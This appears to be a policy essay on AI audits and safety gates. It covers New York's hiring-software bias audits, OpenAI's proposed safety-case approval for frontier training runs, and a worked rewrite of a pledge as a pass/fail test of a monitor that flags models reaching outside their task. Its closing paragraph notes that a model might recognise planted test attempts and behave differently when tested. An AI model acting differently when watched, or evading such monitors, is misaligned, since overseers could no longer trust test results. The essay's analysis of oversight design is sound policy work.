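New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws to require independent audits of AI systems. Since July 2023, employers may use software to score or rank job applicants only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the software.

For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. If the software advances 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The audit requirement is a disclosure rule rather than a gate because the law sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, the employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

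Few employers have disclosed anything. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. These numbers are hard to interpret because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have decided that its managers exercise enough judgement for the law not to apply. An employer that receives a bad audit has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

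Enforcement did little to resolve the doubt. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising, since rejected applicants rarely know how software ranked them. When the department reviewed 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

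Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. Its law should avoid New York's worst problem, because there are so few of these developers that a missing audit will be obvious. The other weaknesses could recur. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its own framework would approve the company even if that framework required very little. A developer that kept up the 75-day pace of OpenAI's Astra releases would also release four or five models between annual audits, so the auditor's report might describe models that customers no longer use.

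### OpenAI's safety-case proposal

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a company should have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before it starts or continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on a Chinese financial news site, describes the sequence in most detail. The training team writes the case for the run. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security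 flaw, later undermines the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately. Training also pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time.

| Rule | What the proposal provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Test and judge fixed in advance | Named approvers and a list of subjects to cover, but no pass mark | Partly |
| Judge independent of the schedule | A dissent from another team and a veto for the head of safety, but all the approvers are executives | Partly |
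| Dates as probabilities | No dates or forecasts | No |
| Default if the gate is unmet | No training without approval, and a pause if the case fails | Yes |
| Public log of changes | Public findings after serious incidents, but not for ordinary approvals | No |
| Outside audit | Auditors can check the evidence but cannot stop a run | Partly |

The vetoes are the best part of the design. On a voting committee, two leaders who want to meet a date can outvote a third who has doubts, but here the third can stop the run alone. But the veto is only as independent as the person who holds it. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research work under one new vice-president in July. If the head of safety reports to that vice-president, refusing a run could mean overruling their own manager. thezvi would also give vetoes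 to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power is not limited to one level of management.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants performance reviews to hold the leaders responsible for a training run accountable for its safety case and any incidents. This gives them a personal reason to take the safety case seriously, but it could also give them one to play down incidents, so someone else should decide what counts as an incident.

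The dissent depends on staff who feel free to criticise a run. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't settle this dispute, but a company could protect future dissents by publishing how many its staff wrote and how many changed a decision.

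On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside auditors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but it may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are much better than a bare requirement to hire an auditor, but they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September, and thezvi fears that OpenAI is retreating from that promise.

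The most serious objection to gates that rely on a safety case comes from Westover (2026), who argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. He says judges would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and dangerous projects would go ahead "with a stamp of approval". He also argues that a gate at deployment comes too late. OpenAI's proposal partly answers the second point by placing its gate before training, but it doesn't answer the first. A judge with no pass mark and no established method can refuse a clearly bad case, but may well let the schedule settle a doubtful one. Safety cases can fail even in fields with far more experience of writing them, as the Nimrod's did.

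### The argument for dates

Dates are still useful under these rules, because the work may never be ready if nobody has to finish it. Safety work competes with products that bring in money, and without a date there is no particular day on which someone has to explain why it isn't done.

In an experiment published in 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch paid 60 students to find errors in three texts over three weeks. Students with a fixed deadline each week found the most errors, students who chose their own deadlines found fewer, and students with a single deadline at the end found the fewest. Proofreading is far simpler than securing an AI model, but a company with an undated safety goal can put off the work just as the students could.

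Dates also make people accountable. A company that promises to publish its safety policy "when ready" can never break that promise. Because the companies at Seoul had a date, everyone could see on 10 February 2025 which of them had published nothing. Dates help teams coordinate too, because an auditor cannot reserve staff for a test that might happen at any time. Even the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, after describing what the Node 2 date had done, called schedules "essential tools" and thought aggressive ones were often a sign of a healthy institution.

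Dates also matter in AI because a gate protects the public only from what it holds back, and companies keep running and improving their existing models while the safety work continues. If a better defence against theft arrives two years late, a thief may already have stolen the current model, even if the gate held. Waiting for better evidence also has a downside, as it does for patients who need a new drug.

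These are good reasons to set dates for doing the work, holding the review and publishing the result, but not for letting the date determine the result. The shuttle programme could have kept both its 5 December date for reporting on the foam and its ambitious plan for the station if an unfinished report had stopped the next launch.

### A dated promise rewritten as a gate

The White House Accord companies pledged to adopt "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027, but the pledge is vague enough to need rewriting. The version below applies the six rules to one control, the monitoring system that should detect when a model tries to enter computer systems outside its task. The numbers are illustrative.

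| Rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Test | Outside testers plant 300 attempts of kinds that the monitoring team has not seen. The system must flag all 300 within 30 minutes. After a failure, the company may retest once, with new attempts. |
| Judge | The auditor scores the test and the board's independent committee opens the gate. Nobody whose pay depends on the release date takes part. |
| Forecast | The company estimates a 60% chance of passing by 31 January and an 85% chance by 31 March. |
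| Default | On 31 January the company publishes the result, pass or fail. It releases no more capable model until the system passes. A pass lapses after six months, or earlier if the company substantially changes the system. |
| Log | The company publishes any change to these terms within a week, with the reason and whether the system would have passed the old version. A change does not apply to a model already in testing. |
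| Audit | The auditor publishes how many attempts it planted, how many the system missed and which serious faults remain open. |

The limit on retests matters as much as the pass mark. If the attempts are independent, a system that misses 1% of them has about a 5% chance of flagging all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). Without any improvement, its chance of passing rises to about 10% with one retest and about 40% with ten tries in total. A better system that misses only 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing the first time and a 93% chance with one retest. So a single retest gives a good system a fair chance without making it much easier for a poor one to pass.

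A company that signed this version would take on a risk of delay, which by its own forecast is 40% at the end of January. The company and its auditor would also know what to work on. The test covers only one control, so passing it wouldn't show that the model was safe. Its result could also mislead if the model recognised the planted attempts as a test and behaved differently in real use. The testers would need to look for signs of this in the model's recorded reasoning, and the committee would have to decide before the test how to respond if they found any.
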